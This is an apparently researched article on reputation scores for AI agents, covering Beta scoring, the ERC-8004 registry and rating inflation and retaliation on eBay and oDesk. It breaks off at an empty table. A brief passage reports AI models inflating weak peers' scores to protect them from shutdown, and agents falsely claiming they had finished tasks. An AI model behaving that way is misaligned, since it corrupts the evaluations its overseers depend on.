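# Reputation Scores Among AI Agents: Wrongful Exclusion and the Right to Contest It

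## How reputation scores are made and how AI agents use them

A reputation score summarizes how a person, firm or piece of software has behaved in past dealings. Strangers use it to guess how that party will behave next. Auction sites such as eBay made these scores familiar in the 1990s. Developers are now building versions for AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that act on someone's behalf, for example by buying, hiring or delegating. An agent may look up other parties' scores before dealing with them and may have a score of its own.

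In an invented but ordinary case, a small firm sells printed packaging and gets most of its orders from purchasing agents that compare suppliers for larger companies. Ten customers have rated the firm, nine of them well, so its score is 90%. The purchasing agents skip any supplier below 85%. Then a courier loses a parcel and the buyer's agent files a bad rating. The firm now has nine good ratings out of eleven, or 82%, and the agents stop contacting it. Three good orders in a row would raise the score to 86%, but they would have to come from those same agents. Nobody tells the owner about any of this, so the owner sees only a drop in business that month.

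The exclusion is wrongful if the firm's actual conduct would have met the buyers' standard. How likely such exclusions are, and whether anyone can undo them, depends on how ratings are turned into scores and how buyers use those scores to place orders.

### From one dealing to the next

The process is a loop that starts with a transaction. The buyer's agent orders boxes, which may or may not arrive. The rater, the person or agent on the other side of the deal, then records a judgement as stars, a number, or a yes or no. This leaves out a lot of information, so the packaging firm's record now shows a bad mark but doesn't mention the courier.

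Sometimes the rater cannot see who did the work. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper on markets in which AI agents trade with each other, describes a user who gets an answer from one agent that drew on three others. The user sees only the first agent, so the system has to trace the credit back through the chain. Presumably it would have to trace blame the same way.

A service called an aggregator then turns the raw ratings into a score. It decides which ratings to count, how much weight to give old ones and what formula to apply. A routing agent, which decides who gets a task, purchase or reply, looks up the score. It might weigh the score against price, rank all the candidates by score, or stop dealing with anyone below a threshold. The candidate it picks gets another chance to earn a good rating, while the other candidates' records stay the same.

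*Virtual Agent Economies* also distinguishes between individual trust, which an agent bases on its own dealings with a supplier, and community trust, where agents share information and hold a common view. If trust is individual, the packaging firm loses only the customer it made unhappy, but a shared score carries that customer's opinion to every buyer who looks it up.

Sharing reputation scores discourages cheating. If a good reputation is worth more over the years than the profit from one swindle, even a selfish agent has a reason to behave. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of agent markets, treats reputation as a kind of capital for the same reason. The model assumes, but does not measure, that a better and longer record brings in at least as much business as a worse or shorter one. It is hard to see why anyone would build a reputation system in which this was false. Courts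 are a poor substitute for reputation in small online deals, as Jøsang and Ismail (2002) pointed out in *The Beta Reputation System*, because it is often unclear which country's law applies and a lawsuit often costs more than the contract is worth.

### The mean and the Beta score

The simplest score is the mean, which is the number of successes, *s*, divided by the number of dealings, *n*. Seven successes in eight dealings give 7/8, or 0.875. The mean can mislead when a record is short. A newcomer with one success in one dealing gets a perfect score of 1/1, which places it above a firm with 98 successes in 100.

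Jøsang and Ismail's Beta score deals with this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record:

score = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Seven good dealings and one bad now give a score of 8/10, or 0.8. The newcomer with one happy customer scores 2/3 and the firm with 98 successes in 100 scores 99/102, or about 0.97, so the firm sensibly ranks higher. A party with no record scores 1/2, which the authors treat as neutral.

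The formula follows from assuming that each party has a fixed but unknown probability of dealing well and that, before any evidence comes in, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* dealings, the reasonable beliefs about that probability follow a beta distribution, whose average is exactly (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The two imaginary dealings matter less as the record grows. With 700 good dealings and 100 bad, the Beta score is 0.874 and the mean is 0.875.

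*Tempting the Agent* distinguishes the *level* of a reputation, how favourable the ratings are, from its *maturity*, how much evidence is behind them. The mean reflects only the level, while the Beta score also reflects some of the maturity because it pulls records with little evidence towards the middle.

That choice can decide who gets work. With nine good ratings out of ten, the packaging firm had a mean of 0.90 but a Beta score of 10/12, or 0.83. Buyers who applied the 85% threshold to Beta scores would have skipped it before the courier lost anything. A new supplier would need five successes in a row to pass the threshold, but its starting score would get it no orders.

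Jøsang and Ismail also allowed for old ratings to fade. They used a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, and each new rating multiplies the weight of every earlier one by that factor. With a factor of 0.9, a rating keeps about 35% of its weight after ten more have come in. Ratings fade only when new ones arrive, not as time passes, so if a party's latest rating is bad and it gets no new dealings, that rating stays at full weight indefinitely.

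### ERC-8004, a public registry for agents

The most concrete way so far for an AI agent to look up a stranger's record is ERC-8004, a standard for keeping agents' identities and ratings on Ethereum. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared database that many computers keep in sync and no single operator can quietly edit. *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, still describes ERC-8004 as a proposed standard, but the standard's contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) have been live since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of how ERC-8004 works in practice, based on its use on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

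ERC-8004 has three registries, or shared databases. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a digital token, which points to a file listing the agent's name, abilities and contact points. Owners can transfer the token, and the agent's identity goes with it. The Reputation Registry stores the ratings. The Validation Registry is for independent checks, in which a third party might re-run an agent's work and record whether it passed. Xiong and colleagues found no working Validation Registry on any of the three chains by May 2026, which left client ratings as the system's only evidence about the quality of an agent's work.

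A rating consists of a number, which may be negative, and two optional tags that name what the number measures. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, written for developers, gives examples: 87 under the tag "starred" for a quality rating of 87 out of 100, 99.77 under "uptime" for the percentage of time a service was reachable, and 560 under "revenues" for an agent that has earned $560. The rater can also link to a file with more detail, such as the task and a proof of payment.

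The contract lets anyone rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators, and a rater does not need to have hired the agent. The early drafts were stricter. In the first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) had the agent authorise a client to leave feedback when it accepted the client's task. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept that permission, as a signed message, and fixed the rating scale at 0 to 100. The live version has neither the permission requirement nor the fixed scale. Requiring permission keeps out strangers who never dealt with the agent, but it also gives the agent some say over who may criticise it. The later draft acknowledged that the requirement would only partly hold back spam.

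An agent that thinks a rating is wrong cannot revoke it. Only the rater can, and the design has no judge who could overrule the rater. A revoked rating stays in the public record with a flag, and the registry's summary function leaves it out of the average. Anyone can attach a response to a rating, but a response does not change the average. The draft on Ethereum's site gives the examples of a rated agent showing that it paid a refund and an analytics service tagging a rating as spam. An agent in the packaging firm's position could post the courier's written apology next to the bad rating, and a routing agent that reads only the number would still find 82%.

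It also has no official score, so two buyers can correctly look up the same agent and get different results. Anyone who calls the summary function must list which raters to count, and the function returns the unweighted mean of those raters' unrevoked ratings, optionally filtered by tag. If three clients have rated an agent 90, 95 and 20, a buyer that trusts only the first two gets 92.5, and a buyer that trusts all three gets 68.3.

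The designers, De Rossi and colleagues, deliberately kept only essential data on the blockchain to save costs, and wanted the scoring to happen elsewhere so that specialised services could offer more sophisticated methods. According to the SATI guide, each marketplace, explorer or insurer must build its own way to filter, weight and rank the ratings. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) proposes one such method, adapted from the PageRank algorithm that ranks web pages by their links. An agent gains standing on a topic when agents with standing on that topic use its services. The method has so far been tested on a benchmark of 50 agents.

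This flexibility makes scores harder to challenge. The raw ratings are public and permanent, which is more than most commercial platforms offer. But the aggregator or the buyer holds the list of raters, the formula and the threshold that led to a particular refusal, and the standard does not require either to disclose them. The ratings may also be fake. Xiong and colleagues found that few are tied to a verifiable dealing and that a fake one costs a few cents at most.

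### Cut off, or kept on a shorter lead

ERC-8004 stores ratings but does not specify how an agent should use them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind offer a plan for this in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how an AI agent or a person should hand tasks to others. In their terms, an agent's reputation is its track record, which anyone can see and check, while trust is a bar that each delegator sets privately for a particular task. An agent with an excellent reputation can therefore still fail to qualify for a high-stakes job.

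In their scheme, a delegator uses scores to filter candidates for a task. The chosen agent's score then determines how much freedom it gets. An agent with low trust works under mandatory oversight and caps on the value of its transactions, while an agent with a high reputation works with little interference. A score above a trusted threshold can also earn an agent standing permissions for routine, low-risk work. If an agent's score drops suddenly, an automatic circuit breaker should immediately cancel its active permissions, all the way down the chain of agents it has delegated to.

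An agent under a cap can still rebuild its reputation, because it gets small jobs and those jobs produce ratings. An agent shut out by the filter has no such route, and neither does one below the minimum score required for any work in *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed economy of agents. The capped agent is still at a disadvantage, though, because lower trust means higher monitoring costs for the delegator, according to the paper that describes the caps. An agent with a poor score therefore costs more to hire even if it charges the same price.

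Tomašev and colleagues recognize that a score can be unfair, as when a trustworthy agent faithfully carries out a human's malicious instruction and its reputation suffers. They propose that agents question or refuse suspicious requests, and that market audits distinguish an agent's own failures from bad instructions. They also suggest damping factors, so that one failure does not change a reputation too much. They do not describe an appeal that a rated party could start itself.

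### Who is harmed, and what fair treatment would mean

An AI agent's gains and losses fall on its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. If a translation agent stops appearing in any buyer's search results, the small company that runs it loses the income. Reputation scores also affect a second large group, the sellers, freelancers and customers that agents deal with. These people may never have chosen to use an AI agent, but one now decides whether to answer them. Tomašev and colleagues expect human users to maintain their own reputations in these markets, to limit fraud. Buyers also lose when their agents screen out a supplier who would have done the job well and cheaply.

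The packaging firm did not get due process, an old legal idea that means notice of a decision, its reasons, a chance to answer, and an impartial decider. Contestability is a newer and more practical idea. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) defines it as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision". For a challenge to a reputation score to be effective, the error must be corrected wherever it had effect. If three aggregators copied the bad rating before the rater revoked it, correcting only the registry leaves the firm shut out by everyone who uses the copies.

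Landau and colleagues argue that people need more than an explanation to contest an automated decision. They must be told that an automated system played a part in their case, in terms they can understand and with enough detail to know what they would have to show to win. The system must also be able to reproduce the decision from the same inputs at the time of the challenge. This last condition is hard to meet for agents because, although the ratings on a blockchain will still be there a year later, a buyer who wants to re-run the choice would also need the old list of raters, the old formula and the old version of the AI model.

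Landau and colleagues focus their recommendations on the US government because constitutional due process binds governments. When an agency cuts off someone's benefits, the Constitution often requires a way to contest the decision. A private marketplace that delists a seller, or a purchasing agent that skips one, owes the seller only what statute and contract require. That includes a legal right to reasons for some kinds of score, but not for many others. When a government relies on a private score, Landau and colleagues want officials to require the company that supplies it to let people contest it.

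### How much of this happens today

AI agents respond to ratings, often far more strongly than people do. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had shopping agents built on 17 models choose between two products of the same kind in over 80,000 trials. The two products' ratings never differed by more than ten percentage points. Having the higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 5 percentage points among 30 human participants and by 81.2 points for one of the models.

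These results call for caution because the main trials included no information about what the user cared about, the ratings belonged to products rather than sellers or agents, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a separate experiment on shopping agents, found that price, ratings and reviews affect agents' choices in the expected directions, but that the size of the effects varies greatly between models. A seller whose score drops might therefore lose a few sales or nearly all of them, depending on which model its customers' agents run on at the time.

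There is much less evidence that agents pick *each other* by score. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, OB-David examined the Ethereum registry from its launch to 9 June 2026. About 95% of the registered agents had no client on record, and agents rarely rated one another. A commenter objected that much of the activity may happen off the blockchain, and OB-David agreed that a good part of it probably goes unrecorded because of Ethereum's high fees.

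The registries have grown enormously since then, at least in number of registrations. Around the end of November 2026, ASPERN's *Rating changes*, a page on a private tracking site, showed 2.36 million ERC-8004 registrations and 911,582 ratings. Only about one in ten registered agents had any rating, and 92% of those had exactly one rater. If that rater left only one rating, the agent's mean is that rating, and its Beta score is 0.67 or 0.33. The site had traced a total of $170,215 in payments between agents.

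These counts don't measure how often agents consult a score before hiring, because reading a blockchain leaves no record on it. The thresholds, value caps and circuit breakers in *Intelligent AI Delegation* and *AgentCity* are still proposals. Researchers have directly observed only that an agent choosing between two star ratings on an ordinary shopping site usually takes the higher one.

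## Rating inflation: why most scores sit near the top

If agents usually pick the higher of two ratings, a small gap between ratings can move a lot of business. On the big human marketplaces, nearly all gaps are small. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) cites a study of eBay in which the median seller had 100% positive feedback and a seller with 98% was in the bottom tenth. Passengers gave five stars to nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2019) notes that almost 95% of Airbnb hosts averaged between 4.5 and 5 stars.

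High ratings may all be deserved. Platforms remove the worst sellers and buyers return to the best ones, so a healthy market would produce some rise in ratings. To distinguish better service from lower standards, researchers need a second measure of how satisfied the raters were, and Filippas and colleagues had two such measures.

### Ten years of ratings on a freelance platform

Their data come from a large online labour market, which Garg and Johari identify as oDesk. Firms there hire freelancers for remote work such as programming, design and data entry. After each job, the employer rates the worker from one to five stars on six criteria, including quality of work and keeping to schedule, and the platform combines these into one rating for the job. A worker's score is the average of those ratings, with expensive jobs counting for more.

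The average rating on one labour platform rose from 3.74 stars at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 by May 2016. The share of jobs that earned a perfect five went from 33% to 85% in six years. Ratings of three stars or lower fell from nearly 30% of the total to about 4%. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which Filippas and colleagues could get data: a rival labour platform, a home-sharing site, a rental market for durable goods and a market for services. On the first platform, the rise was much the same for first-time employers, first-time workers, jobs under $100 and jobs over $1,000, so a change in who used the site can't explain it.

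In April 2013 the platform began asking employers an extra question, whether they would hire the freelancer again for a similar project. It promised not to show the answer to the freelancer or to future employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% were giving three stars or lower in public. Of the employers who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave the same freelancer four stars or more. Hardly any employers praised a freelancer in private but criticized them in public.

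In June 2014 the platform replaced this question with a private score from 0 to 10. Over the following months the private scores fell while the public ratings for the same jobs rose gradually. If the freelancers had been getting better, both should have risen.

The private scores cover only a short period, and most of the inflation had happened years earlier, so Filippas and colleagues turned to the comments that employers wrote next to their stars. They trained a program on 1,492 early reviews to predict the star rating from the words, then ran it on all later reviews. By the standards of those early reviews, the comments from early 2016 deserved an average of 4.25 stars. The actual average was 4.86, up from 3.96 at the start. By this estimate, lower standards account for 67.7% of the rise and happier employers for the rest. When the program was trained on a larger and later set of reviews,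 the estimated share due to lower standards was 56.6%.

A cruder check, which needs no program, is to compare the stars employers gave alongside the same words in different years. A 2020 revision of *Reputation Inflation* reports that employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Across 7,300 pairs of identical sentences from those two years, ratings averaged 0.11 stars higher in 2015, about half of the total rise in ratings over that period.

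The share is less certain than these decimals suggest. An earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put it at "at least 35-45%". But comments can inflate too. One employer, for example, described a freelancer's work as "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". Inflated comments would make all the estimates too low.

### Why raters hold back

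In March 2015 the platform began publishing the private scores. It showed only averages and updated them after every five new ratings, so that workers could not tell who had given which rating. The private scores immediately began to climb, but the comments did not become more positive. The gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the comments widened by about 0.13 points on the ten-point scale, and seemed to keep growing by 0.011 points a month. Filippas and colleagues calculate that at this pace the average would reach the maximum in about seven years, though that is a long extrapolation from little more than a year of data.

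Since the averages hid each employer's rating, fear of retaliation probably doesn't fully explain the inflation. Filippas and colleagues think employers felt guilty about harming workers' prospects. They also mention that workers may have started asking for good private scores because they now had a reason to. In a platform survey, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback.

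They turn the idea into a small mathematical model. A worker does a job well or badly, and the employer posts a good or a bad rating. An employer who got bad work gains some benefit *b* from telling the truth, such as a clear conscience. But a bad rating also cuts the worker's next wage by an amount Δ*w*, and the employer feels a fraction *c* of that loss, through guilt or an angry email. The employer posts a false good rating when

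*b* ≤ *c* × Δ*w*

This explains why ratings are high. The authors argue that they keep rising because a bad rating becomes more damaging as bad ratings become rarer. Once people stop giving two stars for mediocre work, two stars suggests the work was dreadful, so raters become even more reluctant to give it, and eventually everyone gets good ratings.

It's an appealing story, but the basic model does not actually produce it. The wage penalty in the model is

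Δ*w* = θ(1 − θ)(*q*H − *q*L)² / (*k* − *pk*²)

Here θ is the share of strong workers, *q*H and *q*L are the chances that a strong and a weak worker do a job well, *k* is the chance that a random job goes badly, and *p* is the share of employers who rate honestly. Suppose that half the workers are strong and do 80% of their jobs well, while the weak ones do 20% well. If every employer is honest, the penalty for a bad rating is 0.36 of the value of a good job. If every employer lies, the penalty is 0.18. It halves because a good rating no longer means much, so a worker loses less by not having one.

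Employers therefore have less reason to lie as lying spreads. If the benefit of honesty is 0.05, an employer in an honest market is tempted to lie if they feel more than 14% of the worker's loss, but that threshold rises to 28% once ratings are fully inflated. All ratings become good only if nearly every employer feels more than 28% of the loss. Otherwise the market settles between honesty and full inflation. Ratings rise over time in this version because it starts with an honest market and lets employers reconsider after each bad job.

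Filippas and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2020 revision and add a third outcome, a disaster, which only weak workers cause and employers always report. As raters stop punishing mediocre work, a bad rating comes to mean a disaster, and workers who get one are paid less. This can increase the total penalty, but doesn't always. With the numbers above, and disasters in one in ten of the weak workers' jobs, the penalty is a little smaller under full inflation than under full honesty. The upward spiral is possible, but it depends on assumptions that nobody has measured.

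The simpler claim, that giving a harsh rating has a downside for the rater, has better support. After hotels on one travel site began replying to bad reviews, fewer guests left bad reviews, although the hotels had not improved. Ratings are also more spread out for films and restaurants, where a harsh rating is less likely to hurt a particular person.

Unhappy customers who don't leave ratings surely affect scores on many sites. *Harvesting Ratings*, a model of online marketplaces, starts from the fact that rating takes effort and only some buyers bother, which can skew a score even if nobody lies. Missing ratings can't explain the oDesk results, though, because the same employers gave both the harsh private answers and the kind public ones.

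### Less room for a bad rating

Inflation makes a score less informative. In 2007, noise accounted for 32% of the variation in ratings on the labour platform, and differences between workers accounted for the rest. By 2016, noise accounted for 70%. This calculation assumes that workers' abilities did not become more alike over that period. If most workers have a perfect five, no statistical correction can show which of them are better.

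Rating inflation also pushes thresholds up. In 2015 an Uber driver with an average below about 4.6 was at risk of losing access to the app, though that score would have been excellent on oDesk in 2007. Consider a driver with 20 ratings that average 4.8. A single one-star rating lowers the average to 4.62, which is still above the threshold, but a second lowers it to 4.45 and puts the driver at risk of removal.

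In a market where people use the whole scale, the average might be 3.5 and the threshold 3.0. Someone with that average over 20 ratings would fall below the threshold only at the sixth consecutive one-star rating. Recovery is also easier, because a single five-star rating would then bring this person back to the threshold, whereas the driver would need eight in a row.

Bad ratings are rarer in an inflated market, which offsets some of this. Only 0.9% of the labour platform's ratings in 2014–2016 were one-star. If these fell at random, about one worker in 70 would get two or more in 20 jobs. The risk to any one worker is small, but many people would be affected on a platform with over a million ratings. Even with five stars on all their other jobs, these workers would average no more than 4.6, so a single four-star rating would exclude them under a 4.6 threshold. Buyers react to rare bad ratings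 even without a threshold. On eBay, a seller's first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5% into a decline of 8%, according to research that Garg and Johari cite.

Inflation is also unfair to people with old ratings. A freelancer who earned four stars at the start of 2007 was better than average, but that score would look terrible next to those of 2016. oDesk reduced this unfairness by giving more prominence to ratings from the last six months. A registry such as ERC-8004 keeps every rating permanently, so correcting for age would be up to whoever calculates the score.

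### Attempts to spread the scores out

Platforms have mostly tried to curb inflation by making it safer to rate honestly. oDesk always revealed the employer's and the worker's ratings at the same time, so neither could retaliate for a bad rating, but its ratings inflated anyway. When Airbnb introduced the same rule, the share of five-star ratings fell by only 1.5 percentage points. A cruder approach is to cap the number of top ratings. The US Army lets senior officers rate no more than half of their subordinates "most qualified", but that is hard to copy on a marketplace where buyers rate one seller at a time.

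Garg and Johari tried changing the wording of the rating scale instead. For 90 days in the summer of 2018, a large labour market added one question to its feedback form and randomly assigned clients to different versions of it. Some clients rated the freelancer from 0 to 5. Others chose from six phrases ranging from "Worst Freelancer I've Hired" to "Best Freelancer I've Hired", chose from six adjectives, or said how the work compared with their expectations. Nearly 67,000 clients submitted feedback.

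On the numeric scale, 80.6% of freelancers got the top mark, compared with no more than 35.8% on the worded scales. People seem happy to give a five for ordinary work but reluctant to state that it was the best they ever bought. Raters using the worded scales were still generous, and rated over 80% of freelancers "above average" or better.

The worded answers also predicted behaviour better. Clients who chose "Best Freelancer I've Hired" rehired that person at 1.56 times the average rate, compared with 1.18 times for clients who gave a numeric five. Clients who gave any numeric rating below five almost never rehired the freelancer, so in practice the numeric scale had only two levels.

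Worded scales are the most promising remedy anyone has tested, but the test had a big limitation because the answers were private. Filippas and colleagues had found that clients on the same platform scored honestly in private until the scores started to affect people's careers, and nobody tested the worded scales under that condition. The scales showed no inflation over the 90 days, but clients who rated many freelancers became more generous, by as much as a full point after 100 ratings.

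Another approach is to keep the rating form unchanged and rely on stricter raters. Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub (2024), in *Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters*, divided Yelp users by the average rating they gave. They drew small samples from the harshest quarter and the most generous quarter and used each to rank about 3,100 restaurants. The harsh raters were better at picking out the restaurants with an overall score of 4.5, presumably because the generous ones gave five stars to nearly everything. The test measures agreement with Yelp users overall, which is not quite the same as food quality.

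A buyer using ERC-8004 could switch to strict raters today, since anyone who requests a summary score already has to choose which raters to count. The buyer would also have to lower the cutoff, because keeping it at 4.6 would leave almost no agents to hire.

### Do AI raters inflate too?

Much of the inflation in people's ratings comes from guilt and awkwardness, which an AI agent may not feel. Developers already use AI models to grade other agents' work on a large scale, mostly for testing and training. Researchers have started to check those grades.

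*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 27 AI judges on 1,019 recordings of agents carrying out tasks on computers and phones. Human reviewers had already marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The judges accepted failed attempts far more often than they rejected successful ones, and their typical mistake was to believe an agent that wrongly said it had finished. On 284 especially hard cases, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge was right 52% of the time. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes the same pattern as "agreeableness bias", meaning that AI judges are good at recognising correct work but poor at catching incorrect work.

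This leniency differs from the kind Filippas and colleagues found. The employers on oDesk knew the work was bad and kept quiet, whereas the AI judges were fooled. Better evidence, such as a delivery record, might fix the judges' errors, but anonymity would not. AI models also show signs of something closer to human reluctance. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which models inflated the scores of weak peers to save them from being shut down.

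Not all studies find that AI raters score near the top. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites studies in which AI essay graders gave lower marks than humans and penalised small errors that humans let pass. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that several studies found AI raters bunching their scores in the middle of the scale rather than at the top.

*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to agents rating each other. Twelve models answered 420 questions and graded one another's answers from 1 to 10. Most graded their own answers higher than their peers did, which is a good reason not to let agents rate themselves. Some models were much more generous than others, and higher-ranked models tended to grade more harshly. Even so, on two sets of questions with known answers, a model's average grade from its peers correlated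 strongly with its accuracy (0.90 and 0.87). On open-ended questions, agreement with a human grader was moderate, at 0.52.

This is thin evidence about inflation, because it comes from one-time tests in which no seller's income was at stake. No one appears to have followed AI raters in a working market long enough to see whether their standards slip. Their scores might also be inflated from the start. When Garg and Johari's numeric question appeared in 2018, clients inflated their answers from the first day because they had already learned that a five means only acceptable work. Models trained on millions of human reviews may have learned the same thing.

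A mixture of strict and lenient raters could cause more wrongful exclusion than uniform leniency. Suppose a seller has 20 ratings averaging 4.8, all from people who give five stars for ordinary work. Then three customers switch to a purchasing agent that reads the scale literally and gives three stars for a satisfactory order. The seller's average falls to 4.57, below a 4.6 threshold, even though none of the customers was unhappy.

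## Retaliation against honest raters

On many platforms both sides of a deal rate each other, so a purchasing agent that honestly rates a satisfactory order three stars may get an undeserved bad rating in return. Such retaliation also deters other customers from leaving ratings, which makes it harder for good newcomers to stand out from bad ones.

### Why sellers waited on eBay

Until May 2008, an eBay buyer and seller could each rate the other positive, neutral or negative after a sale, and the site published each rating immediately. Whoever waited could see the other's rating before giving one in return.

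Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 transactions from seven countries in 2006 and 2007. Buyers and sellers each left ratings about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of transactions, but both rated in 64%. Sellers left a rating 87.4% of the time if the buyer had already rated, and 51.4% otherwise.

Some of this was useful, because after a smooth sale sellers often promised a good rating in return for one, which got good deals onto the record. The ratings that buyers and sellers gave each other also tended to match, much more closely when the seller rated second. The correlation between the two ratings (Kendall's tau, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement) was 0.88 when the seller went second and 0.35 when the buyer did. If the ratings matched only because a bad deal leaves both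 sides unhappy, the order shouldn't matter much. Sellers' negative ratings came a median of 18 hours after a negative rating from the buyer, compared with three days after a positive one.

Buyers had reason to fear retaliation because about 65% of traders had both bought and sold, and eBay combined the ratings from both roles into one score. A buyer who complained about a broken camera could lose sales of their own. Sellers may have retaliated out of anger, but a reputation for retaliating also helped them by discouraging complaints from future buyers, who could see the exchange in the seller's history.

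Retaliatory ratings were rare, occurring in less than 1.2% of cases where both sides left a rating. Silence from dissatisfied buyers was probably much more common. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay deals, yet fewer than 2% of the ratings left by American and German buyers were not positive. The 21% estimate depends on assumptions about why people stay silent.

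### Hiding the rating or the rater

One remedy is blind rating, where neither side sees the other's rating until both have rated or the deadline has passed. Another is one-sided rating, where only the buyer rates. eBay considered a milder version of one-sided rating that kept the old ratings and added "detailed seller ratings", which buyers gave and sellers saw only as averages.

Bolton and colleagues tested both ideas on 192 students in a Cologne laboratory in April 2007. In each of 60 rounds, a seller auctioned an item to three potential buyers and then chose its quality, from 0 to 100%. The winner paid automatically, so buyers could not cheat and sellers had no honest reason to rate them badly. The students switched between buying and selling, and kept their ratings when they changed roles.

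Under both designs, buyers were about 8 percentage points more likely to give a negative or neutral rating for goods of the same quality. Blind rating also reduced the share of deals that buyers rated from 80% to 68%, and the share that sellers rated from 60% to 34%. The extra one-sided scores barely changed how often people rated. They raised efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the students achieved, by 27%. Blind rating raised it by 16%, but with only eight independent groups per design, that increase could be chance.

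The result most relevant to exclusion is that the old rules made it harder for new sellers to earn trust. A seller needed at least six more positive ratings than negative ones before buyers could expect to gain by trusting them, compared with one more under either new design. Fear of retaliation made positive ratings so uninformative that new sellers had to collect many more of them.

eBay chose the detailed ratings and introduced them in spring 2007. It showed sellers an average only after they had received ten ratings. Of the buyers who gave the lowest detailed scores, about 15% still left a positive public rating. Sellers retaliated against 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 46.8% of those whose public rating was also negative. Anonymity clearly protected people. But some unhappy buyers were still leaving praise in the more prominent of the two systems.

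### What happened when eBay banned retaliation

In May 2008 eBay barred sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, studied sales of electronics from the year before the ban and the year after. Before the ban, sellers had responded to 37% of negative or neutral ratings with one of their own. Afterwards the share of negative ratings from buyers halved, even though complaining had become safer. Low detailed ratings also fell by 19% and disputes by 17%. These declines suggest that buyers had less to complain about.

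Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 eBay users through the same change. They measured sellers' conduct by the detailed ratings, which were anonymous before and after the ban, so buyers had no new reason to fill them in differently. The average rose from 4.71 to 4.76, and ratings were so bunched together that this was like moving from the 40th percentile of sellers to the 60th. Sellers with below-average records improved the most. Klein and colleagues also read 470 older complaints, mostly about poor communication or items that never arrived. Sellers could probably fix many of these problems easily.

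The two studies differ on whether the ban also drove bad sellers out. Klein and colleagues found no rise in the rate at which sellers left, and no drop in activity among the weaker ones. Hui and colleagues attributed 49–77% of the improvement to weak sellers leaving or losing market share, and the rest to better service.

The results may differ partly because the two teams studied different sellers. Klein and colleagues drew their sample a year before the ban and could judge only sellers with at least ten detailed ratings in a year. By May 2008, these were sellers who had stayed in the market. Hui and colleagues had data on every electronics transaction, including those of small and short-lived sellers, who are more likely to quit. But when Hui and colleagues applied their own method to Klein's data, they still credited 48–58% of the improvement to changes in who was selling, so the methods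 must differ as well.

Klein and colleagues tested whether exits sped up when the ban began. Hui and colleagues instead estimated how much of the improvement came from sales shifting between sellers and how much from changes in conduct. In an invented example, a careful and a careless seller each make 100 sales, of which 2% and 10% go badly, for a total of 12 bad deals. After the ban, the careless seller makes 50 sales and 8% go badly, while the careful one makes 150 and still has 2% go badly, for a total of 7. With no change in conduct, the shift in sales alone would have reduced the total to 8, so it accounts for four of the five bad deals avoided. If you instead hold sales fixed and change only the conduct, the total falls to 10, which leaves three of the five to the shift in sales.

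This accounting can attribute exits to the ban that would have happened anyway, because weak sellers leave eBay all the time. A third of the below-average sellers in Klein's sample had left by May 2009, compared with 18% of the others, but exits didn't visibly jump when the ban began. Hui and colleagues report that their result holds in a simulation that allows for existing trends. However, their direct estimate of the rise in exits is either 1.6% or 16.5%, depending on how many months of inactivity count as leaving, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out the effects of other changes at eBay or in the economy. There is strong evidence that sellers behaved better, but much weaker evidence that the ban pushed bad ones out.

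Neither study measures how much the ban harmed honest sellers. In surveys and online forums, some eBay sellers had complained of buyers who threatened to leave a bad rating unless they got more than they had paid for. After the ban, a seller could no longer give such a buyer a bad rating to warn others. Large sellers fought the change, and it's hard to say how much of their opposition was self-interest.

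Airbnb chose blind rating instead. The economist Andrey Fradkin and colleagues analysed an experiment on the site and found that this rule reduced retaliation and lowered ratings, but had no detectable effect on market outcomes. This may be because ratings changed too little to give hosts a new reason to behave differently or guests much new information.

### When both sides can delete a bad rating

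From 2004 to 2008, eBay also let a buyer and seller withdraw their ratings if both agreed. This was meant to let a seller clear a complaint by putting things right. But a seller who didn't intend to do that could give the buyer a bad rating too, then use it to bargain for a mutual withdrawal. One writer recommended this to online sellers in 2007 because it "gives you leverage in further negotiations".

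Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, tested rating withdrawal in a laboratory with 248 participants. In the two-sided markets, buyers could refuse to pay and sellers could send poor goods. Each side rated the other and then had a chance to make amends. In half of these markets, they could also vote to withdraw the ratings. If both agreed, both ratings became positive.

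| Two-sided markets | No withdrawal | Withdrawal allowed |
|---|---|---|
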